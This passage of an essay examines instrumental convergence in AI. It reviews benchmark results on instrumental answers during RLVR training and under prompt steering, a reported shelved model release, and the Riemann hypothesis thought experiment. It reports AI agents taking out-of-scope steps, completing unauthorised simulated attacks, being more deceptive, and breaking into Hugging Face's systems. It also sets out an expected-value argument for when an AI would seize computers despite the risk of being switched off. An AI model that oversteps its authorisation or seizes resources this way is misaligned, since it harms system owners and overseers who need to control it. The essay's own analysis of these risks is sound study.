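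The newest study to use the benchmark, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026), tested sixteen successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, from different points in its training. The model gave instrumental answers to 25.0% of the scenarios after it had learned from example answers, and to 38.2% after it had also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and coding. The rate reached 46.1% at step 200 of that stage and then fell to 11.8% by the end. The rate for a larger model in the same family also ended lower than it began, at 22.4% compared with 35.5%.

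Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a decline, but the decline is clearer than the rise. Most of the increase happened before reinforcement learning started, and the peak at step 200 is only six answers out of 76 above the starting point for that stage. The two judging models' verdicts also matched least often at the peak, on 55% of answers, compared with 88% by the end.

So more reinforcement learning doesn't always mean more instrumental behaviour. But acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown doesn't help a model solve a maths problem, so this training gave it little reason to learn either. Training on long projects in which extra computers or permissions would help could have a different effect. The benchmark also records only what a model writes. A model might have learned to stop mentioning a plan that it would still carry out.

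A model's answers also depend heavily on what the user has just asked for. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short instruction to the end of the same scenarios. Qwen3-30B Instruct gave instrumental answers 81.7% of the time when the instruction encouraged it to preserve its ability to act, and 2.8% of the time when the instruction required openness and forbade such things as resisting shutdown. Both instructions steered the model, so neither rate shows what it does by default, but the difference of 79 percentage points shows how easily the wording of a test can produce its result.

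### The model OpenAI held back

Outside evaluators build most of these tests from invented situations. Developers see how models behave over many more tasks, and in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, partly because of behaviour the company had seen. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain made the same criticism of how it told users about its work. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

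According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was less prone to stop before a task was complete, which is something users want. But it would also carry on without asking permission, and it sometimes reached for outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. Jain said that it is hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. This is close to Thompson's question from 2000, because training a model not to give up also trains it to get around limits, including some that were put there on purpose.

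The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had shown something similar in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs of simulated cybersecurity tasks, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was given fewer tests. Sometimes GPT-6 Astra reasoned that a step was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

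Ambiguous instructions are a less convincing explanation here than for the maths problems, because in some tests the institute had told the model that anything not listed was off limits. But OpenAI's usual safeguards were not in place, and the model may have suspected that the targets were simulated.

That excuse doesn't apply to an incident in which OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Digital Trends reports that they were trying to complete their assignment. If so, this is the clearest case so far of AI systems gaining access to other people's resources as a means to a goal. The goal came from the people running the test, and the published accounts give no sign that the agents wanted the access for anything else. OpenAI also hasn't said how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped, so its case shows only that the tendency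 was strong enough to stop a release.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In a thought experiment that many people credit to Marvin Minsky, an AI sets out to settle the Riemann hypothesis and takes over the world's resources to build the computers it needs. Yudkowsky gave a version in 2001, in which the AI turned the solar system into computronium, and Bostrom used another in *Superintelligence* (2014). For a long time no real machine could prove the hypothesis, so nobody could compare the story with an actual case.

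On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He had chosen the setting and steered Claude towards combining two ideas, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", in the announcement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes their statement of "full confidence".

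The accounts of the work describe a mathematician and a model trying out arguments, and none mentions Claude seeking computers or permissions beyond those it had. An earlier attempt is just as informative, because it failed. In August, Anthropic described asking Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude couldn't, but it found a smaller result along the way, offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. A machine that cared only about the proof would have had good reason at that point to look for more computers.

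So a system can be intelligent enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis without trying to take over the world to do it, which contradicts the claim that such ability must lead to the attempt. A defender of this necessity claim can still say that Claude's intelligence is too narrow to count. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes seriously the possibility that such skill doesn't extend far beyond fields like maths and coding.

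Yudkowsky wasn't reassured. He called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the news to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything with a definite test of success, including building better AI. His warning is about what AI systems will be able to do, so it doesn't depend on Claude having wanted more power, and Claude's good behaviour doesn't address it.

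Also, no one ran the experiment that Minsky, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind, in which the proof is the AI's only final goal. Claude was helping someone who had asked for help, after training meant to make it behave well towards people, and a company supplied its computers.

Even an AI that did want only the proof might have left the solar system alone. Suppose it has a 98% chance of success with the computers its operators gave it. If it tried to seize all the others, it would have a 5% chance of being caught and switched off first, and would otherwise be certain to succeed. Trying would lower its chance of success to 95%, so it would work with the computers it had. If its chance with those were only 10%, it would try to seize the rest. The story seemed plausible partly because the hypothesis looked so hard to prove that any AI would have a low chance without more computers. It turned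 out to be easier than that, but a harder problem would again give an AI reason to seize them.

The incentive might also remain after the proof is finished. Several independent programs have checked the 17 million lines, and Understanding AI notes that the proof could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs. People accept that level of certainty because they have other goals. An agent whose only goal was to be as certain as possible that the hypothesis had been proved would have a reason to build another checker, and then more computers to run it on, much as Bostrom's agent has a reason to recount its 32 paperclips.
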